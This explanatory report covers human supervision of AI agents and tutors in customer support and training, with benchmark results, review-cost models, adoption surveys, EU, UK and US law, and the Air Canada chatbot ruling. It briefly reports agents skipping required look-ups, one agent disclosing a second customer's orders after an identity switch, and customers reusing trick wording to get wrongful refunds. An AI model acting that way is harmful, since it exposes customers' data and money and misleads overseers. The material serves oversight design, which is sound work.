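# Human supervision of AI in customer support and workforce training

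## What AI does in customer support and workforce training, and what supervising it involves

Companies use AI in customer support to answer questions, change orders and pay refunds. In workforce training they use it to score what trainees do and to tutor them. An AI tutor explains material, sets exercises or gives feedback on performance. Most of these systems run on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce fluent replies. A model connected to a company's order records and payment system is called an AI agent, because it can act as well as converse with customers. Supervising any of these systems means having a skilled person approve, watch or check the work, with the power to change it. How much supervision a company needs depends a good deal on which step goes wrong.

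### One refund, step by step

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, or standard test, that researchers use to compare models, includes a full retail policy for an AI agent at an invented online shop. Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp for a refund.

The agent must first identify the customer by finding her account through her email address, or her name and postcode, even if she has already given her user number. It may serve only one customer per conversation. Next, it looks up the order and the return rule, which covers only delivered orders. The refund can go to the original payment method or to a gift card she already holds, and the agent must refuse to send it anywhere else. Before changing any record, it must list the details and wait for an explicit yes. It then files the return and tells her what happens next. If the request is outside what the agent can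 do, it transfers the conversation to a support worker, a step called escalation.

A person could step in at any of these points. A support worker could confirm a doubtful identity, decide a case that the policy does not cover, or read the reply before it goes out. For a refund, the best place is probably between the decision and the action, because no money has moved yet. The customer also gives her approval at that point, but this is a weak safeguard because she can confirm only that the agent understood her, not that the shop owes her anything. Software can also check the refund at that point, using a fixed check, which is a rule that ordinary code enforces and the AI cannot waive, such as a ceiling on refunds. The rules in Barres and colleagues' policy are instead given to the agent as written instructions, which a model can fail to follow.

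*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 132 customer-service cases in its main comparison, with another language model playing the customer. A case counted as complete only if the agent made the correct decision, did every look-up the policy required, carried out the decision and ended the conversation properly. Completion ranged from 22.7% for MiniMax M3, which ran with its reasoning switched off, to 94.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Yet 12 of the 14 models made the correct decision in more than 90% of conversations. For ten models, the most common failure was procedural. In these cases the agent made the right decision but had usually skipped a required look-up or done it only after deciding.

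A supervisor who reads only the chat will miss most of these failures, because the skipped look-ups show up in the agent's action log. A fixed check that blocks any decision until the look-ups are complete would catch nearly all of them. The harm was probably small, because most of the skipped look-ups concerned a membership tier that did not affect the answer, and agents seldom skipped the identity check.

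### One trainee, from practice to pass or fail

A new support worker might learn to handle complaints by practicing with an AI tutor. The tutor plays an angry customer, the trainee replies, and the tutor gives feedback on what worked and what broke company rules. After several rounds, it scores her against a marking scheme. The score is converted to a pass or a fail, which determines whether she talks to real customers the following week.

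An instructor could approve the exercises and marking scheme before trainees see them, step in when someone gets stuck, re-mark a sample of answers, or make the pass-or-fail decision themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, describes dashboards that let teachers follow each learner's progress. It also says that inaccurate tutoring advice remains a concern and that the best way to combine an AI tutor with human instructors is an open question.

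The steps differ in how long a mistake lasts. An instructor can correct a poor hint in the next session. A wrong rule in the exercise material reaches every trainee who uses it. Passing a trainee who isn't ready puts an unprepared person in front of customers, and a trainee who is wrongly failed may lose a job.

A tutor can also help too much, and this won't show in the student's score. Deng and colleagues tested models as mathematics tutors, with simulated students who wanted either hints or worked demonstrations. The models were scored out of 100 for giving the kind of help the student wanted. All 20 did better with students who wanted demonstrations, averaging 86.6, than with those who wanted hints, averaging 75.3. In one session, the tutor wrote out the whole set-up for a student who preferred hints and left only the final calculation, and the student got the right answer. The study used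 mathematics problems, not workplace exercises, but an instructor who watches only the marks could miss the same thing in a training course.

### Three forms of supervision, and how they differ from advice

Supervision takes three basic forms, which differ in when the person acts.

Under prior approval, a person must accept or edit the AI's output before it takes effect. A refund, for example, waits in a queue until a support worker has read it. This can prevent a harmful action if the reviewer can see the relevant records and looks at them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make approval a formality. Prior approval is also slow and does little about omissions. If the AI doesn't notice that a customer has a valid claim, no refund enters the queue.

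Monitoring with takeover lets the AI act by itself while a person watches and can step in. It suits problems that build up slowly, such as a conversation that goes in circles or a trainee who fails the same exercise four times. It works poorly for single fast actions, because the AI can file a refund in seconds and someone watching twenty conversations will usually learn of it afterwards.

In later review, a person checks a sample of finished work. This comes too late to protect the customers in the sample, although staff can reverse some results, such as a wrong mark. A reviewer who finds a fault can also get the company to fix it before it recurs. A sample can easily miss rare faults. If an agent makes a serious error in one conversation out of 200 and a reviewer reads 100 at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one such error is about 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

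A company can combine forms of supervision. For example, it can require human approval for large refunds, review a sample of small ones, and monitor live conversations for signs of distress.

Some AI systems only advise, for example by suggesting replies to a support worker or drafting comments for an instructor who is marking. The person still does the job, and the AI's output has no effect unless they use it. This differs from prior approval, in which the AI does the job and a person checks it. A trial in which advice made support workers faster would therefore be weak evidence of whether they would catch the errors of an agent that acts. But a worker who sends 99 out of 100 drafts unchanged is approving the AI's work, even if the company calls it advice, and probably without the time that approval needs.

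### The argument for skilled supervision

The argument that skilled people must supervise this work contains four claims. They rest on different evidence, and a reader can accept one while rejecting another.

Deng and colleagues' results support a narrower version of the claim that AI fails on unusual cases. When they varied the customer's behaviour but kept the case the same, the rate of wrong decisions changed little. It was 8.3% with a neutral customer and between 7.7% and 11.5% with the others. Difficult customers had more effect on whether the AI agent completed the required steps. In 34 cases, the policy required the agent to escalate by taking a callback number and notifying a manager. When the customer responded to a refusal by giving up and saying "never mind", the completion rate for these escalations fell from 71.6% to 47.7%. The benchmark cannot test cases that nobody foresaw,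 because its designers worked from a written policy and fixed the right outcome in advance. A supervisor is likely to be most useful in cases the policy doesn't cover.

AI may also misuse the authority a company gives it, either by mistake or because a customer persuades it to. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a simulated retail conversation in which the customer changed identity halfway through. The agent accepted the switch, authenticated the new name and disclosed that person's order information. The customer was a malfunctioning simulator, but a fraudster could type the same words. The episode supports limiting an agent's authority at least as much as monitoring it, since supervisors don't need to watch for access to a second customer's account if the software prevents it within one conversation.

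Another argument for human supervision is that someone must answer for the result. A company cannot discipline a language model, and a trainee who fails will want to appeal to a person who can change the mark. This argument would hold even if the AI never made a mistake, and the law requires human involvement in some decisions. But the person who answers for the result needs access to the evidence and the authority to overturn the outcome, because otherwise that person only takes the blame.

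Finally, helping customers and learners takes judgement about their situation. One type of simulated customer in Deng and colleagues' study doubted her own memory and wanted the AI agent to check a fact against the record. Agents completed her cases more often than any other customer's (78.7% on average) but scored only 37.1 out of 100 on meeting her need, mostly because they accepted her self-correction without checking it. The study included no human support workers, so it doesn't show whether a hurried one would have checked the record.

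### The case for less

The opposing case begins with that missing comparison to human workers. Support workers also misread policies, and two instructors can mark the same answer differently. Gemini 3.8 Flash decided wrongly in 39 of its 1,452 conversations, but without a human team's results on the same cases, a company can't tell whether people would have made fewer mistakes.

Models are also improving quickly, so a rule that a company wrote for last year's model may no longer fit. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports live trials at the digital bank Nubank. A revised card-support agent scored 36.69 points higher than its predecessor on customer satisfaction, measured as the percentage of enthusiastic customers minus the percentage of unhappy ones. When the bank later replaced the underlying model, the share of sessions that customers completed without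 asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. Before that change, the bank screened candidates in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, which is a way to find faults without having a reviewer in every conversation. The trials do not show that supervision was unnecessary, because both compared one AI agent with another, and a customer can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

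Much of the evidence on both sides comes from simulated customers, whose quality varies. Barres and colleagues reported that the simulated customer in an older retail test had an error rate of 40%, with critical errors at 12%. Deng and colleagues had a language model audit their simulated customers, and it passed more than 92% of the conversations for every model in the main comparison. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable proxies for real ones. Nubank's simulated scores tracked its production scores, but the comparison covered only four versions of one agent. Simulation seems good enough to expose faults and rank candidate agents, but not to reliably predict how often an agent will fail real customers.

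Review also takes time, and may save no money overall. In an invented example, an AI agent gets 5 refunds in 100 wrong, each mistake costs $40, and the reviewers' catch rate (the share of the AI's errors that they notice and correct) is 50%. Reviewing 100 refunds then saves $100. At two minutes each and $30 an hour, it also costs $100, before counting the customers' wait and any correct refunds that reviewers wrongly overturn. If the error rate drops to 2 in 100, review saves only $40, so the company loses $60. If the error rate stays at 2 in 100 but each mistake costs $4,000, the same $100 of review saves $4,000. So the case against review is strong for cheap, reversible errors and much weaker for expensive ones.

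### How widely companies use it

Support departments have mostly added AI without large layoffs. Gartner, a research firm, surveyed 321 service leaders in October 2025. Its *Survey Finds Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025) reports that 20% had cut staff because of AI, 55% had kept staffing stable while handling more customers, and 42% were hiring for specialised AI roles. Gartner's *Survey Finds 31% of Service & Support Leaders Have Implemented* (2026), published in April, reports that 31% had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to do so by the end of the first quarter of 2027.

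The difference between 20% and 31% almost certainly doesn't reflect a rise over a few months. Both releases describe a survey of 321 leaders in autumn 2025, so they appear to draw on the same answers, and the 31% includes plans. The April release also reports that 63% were shrinking frontline teams gradually through attrition and that 85% were adding tasks to frontline jobs. Gartner forecasts that many companies will abandon their plans for deep cuts. Customers' preferences may explain some of the caution. In a separate Gartner survey of 5,801 US customers in early 2025, 54% trusted human staff more than AI for product or service recommendations, and 32% trusted AI more.

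Estimates of AI use in training vary widely depending on who runs the survey and who answers it. SHRM, a professional body for human resources, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 17% used it in learning and development, the part of HR that runs training. Synthesia's *AI in Learning & Development Report 2026* (2026) found that 87% of respondents used AI. Absorb Software (2026) surveyed more than 1,700 learning professionals and found that more than a quarter of organisations had not yet adopted AI in learning.

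Synthesia and Absorb both sell software to training departments, and their respondents are probably more likely to be interested in it already. Surveys may also define "use" differently, so someone who drafts a quiz with a chatbot could count as a user in one and not in another. Synthesia's breakdown narrows the gap, since only 36% of its respondents used AI in defined workflows and 9% were beginning to scale it up.

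SHRM's *2026 Learning and Development Executives Benchmarking* found that 32% of organisations offered training in AI skills beyond what compliance required, but this figure covers training about AI and does not measure how many organisations use an AI tutor. It also found that median spending on training per full-time employee fell by 28% in a year, to $299, while the hours of training stayed at eight, which hints at pressure on budgets. In SHRM's *2026 L&D Executives* survey, heads of training expected AI to spread furthest in creating content, personalising courses and tracking skills. The uses highlighted in SHRM's December survey, such as generated quizzes, practice scenarios and course recommendations, belong to the practice stage, not the pass-or-fail decision. In the same survey, 56% of HR professionals said they did not formally measure whether their AI investments succeeded.

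## Finding out where the law requires human involvement

The law requires some supervision regardless of cost or accuracy. Companies often confuse four legal duties: telling people that they are dealing with AI, letting them reach a person, having a person review a decision about them, and overseeing the system as a whole. The first two apply to a conversation, the third applies to a single decision, and the fourth lasts as long as the system is in use. Meeting one duty does little to meet the others. For example, a company may disclose that its chatbot is AI but give customers no way to reach a person, and a support worker who takes over a chat may have no authority to reverse a refusal.

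The dates below are current as of December 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI, which many older summaries still say start on 2 August 2026. The consolidated version of the law on the EU's official register is a better source than a law firm's note from last year.

### Telling people they are dealing with AI

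Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the provider, meaning the company that develops a system or puts its own name on it, to ensure people know they are talking to AI by the start of the conversation. The duty does not apply if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Relying on that exception seems unwise for a fluent voice agent with a human first name, since one sentence at the start is enough to comply.

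The duty covers AI agents as well as chatbots, but not simple automation such as rule-based quick answers, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. It also applies only when a person interacts directly with the AI. It therefore probably doesn't cover a tool that only suggests replies to a support worker. It does cover an AI tutor that plays an angry customer, although a trainee will usually know that she is talking to an AI.

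A separate paragraph of Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text, audio and images in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to do this. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, points out that the extra time never covered the duty to tell people.

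The European Commission has prepared guidelines on Article 50, but whether they have been formally adopted needs checking. The duty under Article 50 does not depend on their adoption. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, made the guidelines applicable only on formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), last updated on 5 November, has versions in Portuguese, Slovak, Swedish and other languages, so the guidelines have probably been adopted.

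### Letting people reach a person

Article 50 gives a customer no right to a human being. That right comes, where it exists at all, from consumer law.

Spain has the clearest requirement. Its Law 10/2025 on customer service, passed in December 2025, lets customers ask for a human operator and forbids companies from using automated answering as their only channel. It covers suppliers of basic services such as energy, water, transport and telecoms, as well as large companies in other sectors. They must answer 95% of requests for a person within three minutes on average. Companies have until the end of December 2026 to adapt, so those that serve Spanish customers should treat the duty as current.

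EU law gives consumers a narrower right when they buy financial services at a distance. Under Directive 2023/2673, a consumer whose bank or insurer uses a chatbot or similar tool can ask for a person before signing a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. Member states have had to apply the directive since 19 June 2026.

The United States appears to have no general federal right of this kind. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill that Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would make companies disclose their use of AI and transfer customers to a US-based person on request. The bill lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it before then. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer finance, announced plans to make banks connect customers to a person at the press of a single button, but no such rule followed. A company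 should not build its support around either proposal, but a button that reaches a person would be an inexpensive way to prepare for both.

### Having a person review a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions when the automation is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

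Article 22 applies only if both conditions are met. When an AI agent refuses a €15 refund on its own, the decision is fully automated, but its effect is hardly significant. If the agent's refusal leaves a household without heating, the effect is significant, so Article 22 applies unless a person really made the decision.

The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) concerned whether an automated credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a lender then refused. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument, holding that the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise a company could separate the scoring from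 the final decision and leave the person with no one to hold to account.

The ruling concerned two separate companies, but its reasoning seems to carry over to a department that acts on its own AI's score. If an AI tutor fails a trainee and her manager confirms every fail it produces, a court would probably look at what determined the result rather than who formally approved it.

Under the 2018 guidelines on automated decisions from EU data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this strictly in 2023, in a case that drivers brought against Uber. Uber said that staff had reviewed the fraud findings that led it to block the drivers' accounts, but the court found that the staff's role was little more than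 symbolic. A company that wants to rely on human review should therefore keep records showing that reviewers opened the file and sometimes changed the result. It can't safely assume that they do, because reviewers readily approve what a machine proposes.

The UK has relaxed the rule but kept the right to human intervention. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law, and the provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Companies may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act itself defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", a test that EU law leaves to guidelines and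 courts.

In California, the privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Those decisions include promotion, dismissal, pay and access to credit. The business must notify people beforehand and let them opt out, though in many cases it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of the opt-out. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

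The three systems differ on when a person can object to an automated decision. In California she may be able to refuse it in advance, while in the UK she mostly challenges it afterwards. But the requirements for the human reviewer are nearly the same, so a company that trains and equips its reviewers properly will have done most of what all three systems require.

### Overseeing the system as a whole

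The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system's performance, suspend its use if it seems to pose a serious risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it on them. It must also tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

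Neither article requires a person to approve every output. Article 14 ties the amount of oversight to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so for some uses it could be enough for a person to monitor the system and take over when needed, or to review outputs later. A company that thinks Article 14 requires a person to accept each output will spend money on those approvals and may still have no one who can stop the system.

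The European Union's omnibus postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, the part of the Act that names high-risk areas. They will not cover a system put into service before that date unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An employer could therefore install a marking system before the deadline, leave its design unchanged and never come under Articles 14 and 26. Few employers will manage this because vendors often replace the underlying models, but it is unclear how large an update must be to count as a significant design change. Companies that use any kind of AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

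Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, state that human involvement does not change this, so a company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a reviewer. Under Article 22, by contrast, a decision falls outside the rule if a reviewer has real power over it.

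An exemption covers systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as averaging marks a teacher has already given. It never applies to systems that profile people, which includes using personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work, so most tools that score trainees will not qualify.

Two entries in Annex III could cover AI used in an employer's in-house course. Point 3, on education and vocational training, lists AI that decides admission, evaluates learning outcomes, assesses the right level of education or monitors tests for cheating, but it applies only within "educational and vocational training institutions". In its draft, the European Commission interprets this phrase broadly to include adult and continuing education, and adds that such institutions normally have accreditation and may issue certificates. A support department that teaches its own returns policy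 doesn't seem to fit that description, though a company academy that awards a recognised qualification might.

The draft classes AI as high-risk if it sets a final grade, or an intermediate grade that feeds into one. A tutor that adjusts exercises and gives hints is not high-risk, even inside an institution. This boundary is easy to cross by accident. In one of the draft's examples, the Commission classes a learning assistant as high-risk because a teacher also uses its end-of-unit reports for grading.

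Point 4, on employment, is more likely to apply to in-house training. It covers AI intended to make decisions on the terms of work, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to someone's behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance. On the Commission's draft reading, training falls under point 4 when the assessment is a condition for promotion or affects pay, grade or keeping the job. Optional training is not automatically covered. "Decision" includes cases where a manager formally decides but relies significantly on the AI's output.

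In the draft's contrasting example, which is outside the class, a company uses AI to assess quiz results in voluntary modules and sends feedback only to the employee. A compulsory course whose scores go to a manager's dashboard with no stated consequence is a common case that falls between the two examples. The draft treats scores that feed into employee files as performance evaluation, and it exempts tools that support workers partly because they report only to the worker. A careful employer would assume that the dashboard brings the system into the class, or would send the scores only to trainees and their instructor for coaching, with no effect on appraisal. Even the second option might not keep the system outside the class, because in the draft's example only the employee receives feedback.

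The new support worker described earlier, whom an AI tutor scores, is probably inside if a fail puts her job at risk.

**A delivery enquiry usually falls outside the high-risk category.** Annex III's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and customer service isn't on it. The nearest entry, point 5, covers eligibility for essential public benefits, creditworthiness, pricing of life and health insurance, and emergency calls. An AI agent that reports where a parcel is does none of these. But the Commission's draft treats linked components as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. If the same agent also assesses whether a customer is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, the whole system is high-risk, so the decision to keep the two functions truly separate is legal as well as technical.

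### Tools that read emotions at work

Supervisors of support workers often buy software that analyses calls, but using it to infer workers' emotions is generally illegal. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Human oversight does not make a banned system lawful. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

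Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, a call centre may not track its employees' anger through their voices or webcams, but it may track customers' anger, for instance to help a worker cope with a difficult call. Recordings contain both voices, so to do this lawfully the call centre needs a tool that analyses only the customer's. It must also tell customers that it is using the tool. From December 2027, this kind of emotion recognition will itself be classed as high-risk.

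The ban covers inferring emotions from biometric data such as voice and facial expression. Under those guidelines, it doesn't cover sentiment analysis of a worker's typed messages, although using the results to judge her performance would come under the employment entry from December 2027. Emotion recognition for personal training is also tolerated under the guidelines, as long as the results don't reach human resources and can't affect assessment or promotion. An AI tutor may therefore tell a trainee that she sounds impatient, but may not include that in her pass-or-fail score.

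### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

None of the four duties requires an AI agent to give correct information. Ordinary civil law covers accuracy, and the best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to another page of the site, where the policy ruled out bereavement claims after travel. Relying on the chatbot's answer, Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98 and later a return flight for C$845.38.

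Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, and months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not refund the difference.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It added that the correct rule was on the linked page, that the terms of its tariff protected it, and that it had offered a $200 coupon.

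The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation and found that Moffatt had proved all five elements: the airline owed a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that reliance caused a loss. Rivers said Air Canada's first argument amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. Air Canada had also not explained why a customer should trust one of its pages more than another, or check one against the other. The tariff defence failed because the airline never produced the tariff, and the coupon didn't count because Moffatt had not accepted it.

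He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. (The decision gives the price of the two tickets as $1,630.36, but they add up to $1,640.36, so Moffatt seems to have received $10 too little.)

Companies cite the ruling widely and rely on it more than its legal authority justifies. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and courts need not follow it. Rivers decided it on written submissions. The customer had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other private law scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. In the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman sees the ruling as an incremental development of earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools.

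The facts of the case also limit how far the ruling applies. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked or what care it had taken. A company with good records of both might defend itself better against a similar claim, and the ruling doesn't settle how much testing or review would have been enough. The chatbot also only described a policy, whereas an AI agent can issue a refund or change a booking.

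The central point is still likely to hold elsewhere, because a company can't easily blame its own website for a wrong statement it published. The case also shows that disclosure and access to a person can achieve little by themselves. Nobody claimed that Moffatt had mistaken the chatbot for an employee. Moffatt had also phoned the airline on the day of the first booking, and an employee said the fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee had mentioned the rule on late claims.

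### Three cases

The table applies the four duties to a company in the EU in December 2026.

| Duty | Delivery question | Refusal of a hardship payment | Automated fail on a course required for promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people it is AI | Yes | Yes, if AI conducts the conversation | Yes, if the AI tutor converses with the trainee |
| Let them reach a person | Only under national law, such as Spain's | Under national law, or the EU rule on financial services | No customer's right applies |
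| Have a person review the decision | Normally no | Yes, if AI decides alone and the effect is serious | Probably yes |
| Oversee the system | No | From 2 December 2027, if it handles public benefits or assesses credit | From 2 December 2027 |

The delivery question is easy to answer. The company has to disclose the AI and, in some countries, offer a way to reach a person. The more realistic risk is liability like that in *Moffatt*, if the AI promises a wrong delivery date and the customer pays for something relying on it.

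Whether an AI system that handles hardship payments is high-risk depends largely on whose money it is. Suppose an energy supplier's AI agent refuses help to a customer who can't pay her bill. If the supplier runs a state scheme on a public authority's behalf, the system probably falls under the entry on essential public benefits, even if it only makes a recommendation to a case handler. The European Commission's draft counts help with energy and water costs among those benefits. If the money comes from the supplier's own goodwill fund, that entry doesn't apply, and the system is high-risk only if it assesses her creditworthiness or serves some other listed purpose.

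Article 22 of the GDPR does not distinguish between public and private money. A refusal that could lead to disconnection is very likely significant, so if the AI agent decided alone, the supplier must rely on one of the three exceptions and provide suitable safeguards. The customer must be able to have the refusal reviewed by someone who can grant the payment. Transferring her to a support worker who can only repeat the refusal would satisfy a right to reach a person but not the right to review.

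The trainee who failed has the strongest claim to human review now, and oversight of the whole system will be required later. Her employer would struggle to rely on consent, because workers can rarely refuse freely, or to show that a contract makes fully automated marking necessary. The practical answer is for an instructor to re-mark every failed test from the original answers before the result takes effect, with the power to change it to a pass. This would probably take the decision outside Article 22, but the system would still be high-risk from December 2027. The employer would also need some assurance that the test measures the skill the promotion requires, and re-marking against the same scheme cannot provide it.

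In the UK, the employer could automate the decision to fail her more freely, but would have to let her contest it with a person. In California, promotion counts as a significant decision, so from 1 January 2027 she would be entitled to notice and either an opt-out or, where the rules allow it instead, an appeal to a person.

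## Deciding which support requests AI may settle alone

For most support requests, a company can legally choose whether a person must approve the answer. It should make that choice separately for each kind of request. An overall accuracy figure is little help, because an AI agent that gets 98 conversations in 100 right may make its two mistakes on requests where errors do the most harm.

### Sorting the requests

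A company should group requests by what the AI agent could do, not by what the customer asks about. For example, "Where is my parcel?" is only a question if the agent can do no more than read out the tracking record, but it belongs with refunds if the agent can also send a replacement, because the company may then give something away. After setting aside anything the law reserves for human review, the company can assess each group using six questions.

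1. Does the written policy determine the answer? If two experienced support workers could read it and reasonably disagree, a person should decide. Nobody can measure an error rate here, because nobody has settled what counts as an error.
2. Can the company undo a mistake, and will anyone notice it in time? A wrong credit on next month's bill is easy to reverse, so later review may be enough. A payment to a stranger's bank account is usually gone.
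3. What does a mistake cost? The figure should include the customer's losses, and it should count wrong refusals, which never show up as a payment.
4. How often does the agent get this group wrong? The best evidence is a sample of the company's own past cases that support workers have decided again without seeing the agent's answer.
5. How easily can someone check the answer? If checking means comparing two records, software should do it as a fixed check. If it means ten minutes of reading, review is expensive and hurried reviewers will skip it.
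6. Might the customer be vulnerable? Someone who is ill, grieving or in debt loses more from the same mistake and is less likely to contest it. The signs often appear only during the conversation, so the agent needs a way to escalate a single case even in a group that it normally settles alone.

The error rate can also differ between groups of customers. In the user study in *Lost in Simulation*, an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 50.6% of retail tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was wider, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but a company that measures only an overall error rate could easily miss a group with a much higher one.

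### When prior approval pays for itself

Suppose the agent gets a fraction p of requests wrong and each mistake costs L on average. Without approval, the expected loss per request is pL. Reviewers catch a fraction d of the mistakes, which reduces the loss to p(1 − d)L, but each review costs c. Reviewers also spoil some correct answers. If they wrongly overturn a fraction s of them, at a cost of H each time, that adds (1 − p)sH. Approval pays when

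pL > p(1 − d)L + c + (1 − p)sH,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c + (1 − p)sH.

Suppose an AI agent errs in 2% of cases, and reviewers catch 70% of its errors without overturning any correct answers. Each review takes three minutes at $30 an hour, so it costs $1.50. Human approval then saves money if a mistake costs more than about $107 ($1.50 ÷ (0.02 × 0.70)). If reviewers also overturn 1% of correct answers, at a cost of $50 each, the break-even point rises to about $142.

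Because p and d are multiplied, misjudging either by a factor of two has the same effect. If reviewers actually catch 35% of errors, approval is worth its cost only if a mistake costs at least $214. If the agent instead errs in 4% of cases, the threshold is $54. Companies probably tend to overestimate d, because reviewers who approve too readily don't know how many errors they miss. A company can check its estimate of d by planting known errors in the queue.

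In live systems, p can be much higher than 2%. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a support system that answers from a company's list of common questions, asks for clarification or escalates. A review of live conversations put its accuracy at 89.52%, against 79.00% for the system it replaced. With p at 10.5% and d and c unchanged, approval would be worth its cost when a wrong answer costs at least about $20. But many wrong answers to common questions cost less than that, because the customer asks again. The calculation is valid only if p and L come from the same group of requests.

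The rule also assumes that reviewers catch expensive mistakes as often as cheap ones. Suppose that out of 100 mistakes, 90 cost $20 and ten cost $2,000, an average of $218. Reviewers catch 69 of the cheap ones and one of the expensive ones, a catch rate of 70%. With p at 2%, the rule predicts a saving of $3.05 per request, but the real saving is about $0.68, less than half the cost of the review. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists wrong information, policy violations, unfinished transactions and misread intentions as typical support failures. Measuring the catch rate for each type separately would be sensible, because a reviewer who spots a clumsy reply may still miss a policy violation.

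### Five requests

The entries below are assumptions for an ordinary shop or bank, which should replace them with its own figures.

| | Delivery query | $25 refund | $400 disputed charge | Bereavement case | Change of account ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of error | Low | Low | About 10% | Unknown | Low for honest customers |
| Cost of error | A few dollars | Up to $25 | $400 or more | Distress, some money | Possibly the whole account |
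| Reversible? | Yes | Mostly | Sometimes | Only the money | Rarely |
| Ease of checking | Software can do it | Software can do it | About 12 minutes | Hard | Slow, needs documents |
| Discretion | None | Little | Some | A lot | Little |
| Vulnerable customer? | Seldom | Seldom | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Who settles it | AI, with later review | AI, within fixed checks | AI prepares, a person approves | A support worker | AI prepares, a person approves |

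For the delivery query, the main safeguard is that the date must come from the tracking record, not from the agent's own estimate.

If the AI makes errors in 2% of refunds and a reviewer catches 70% of them, having the reviewer approve a $25 refund costs $1.50 and saves about $0.35 on average. This assumes that the errors are independent. A customer who finds wording that tricks the AI can reuse it and share it, so one weakness may lead to thousands of wrongful refunds. Limits per customer and per day protect against this better than a reviewer, who sees one plausible refund at a time.

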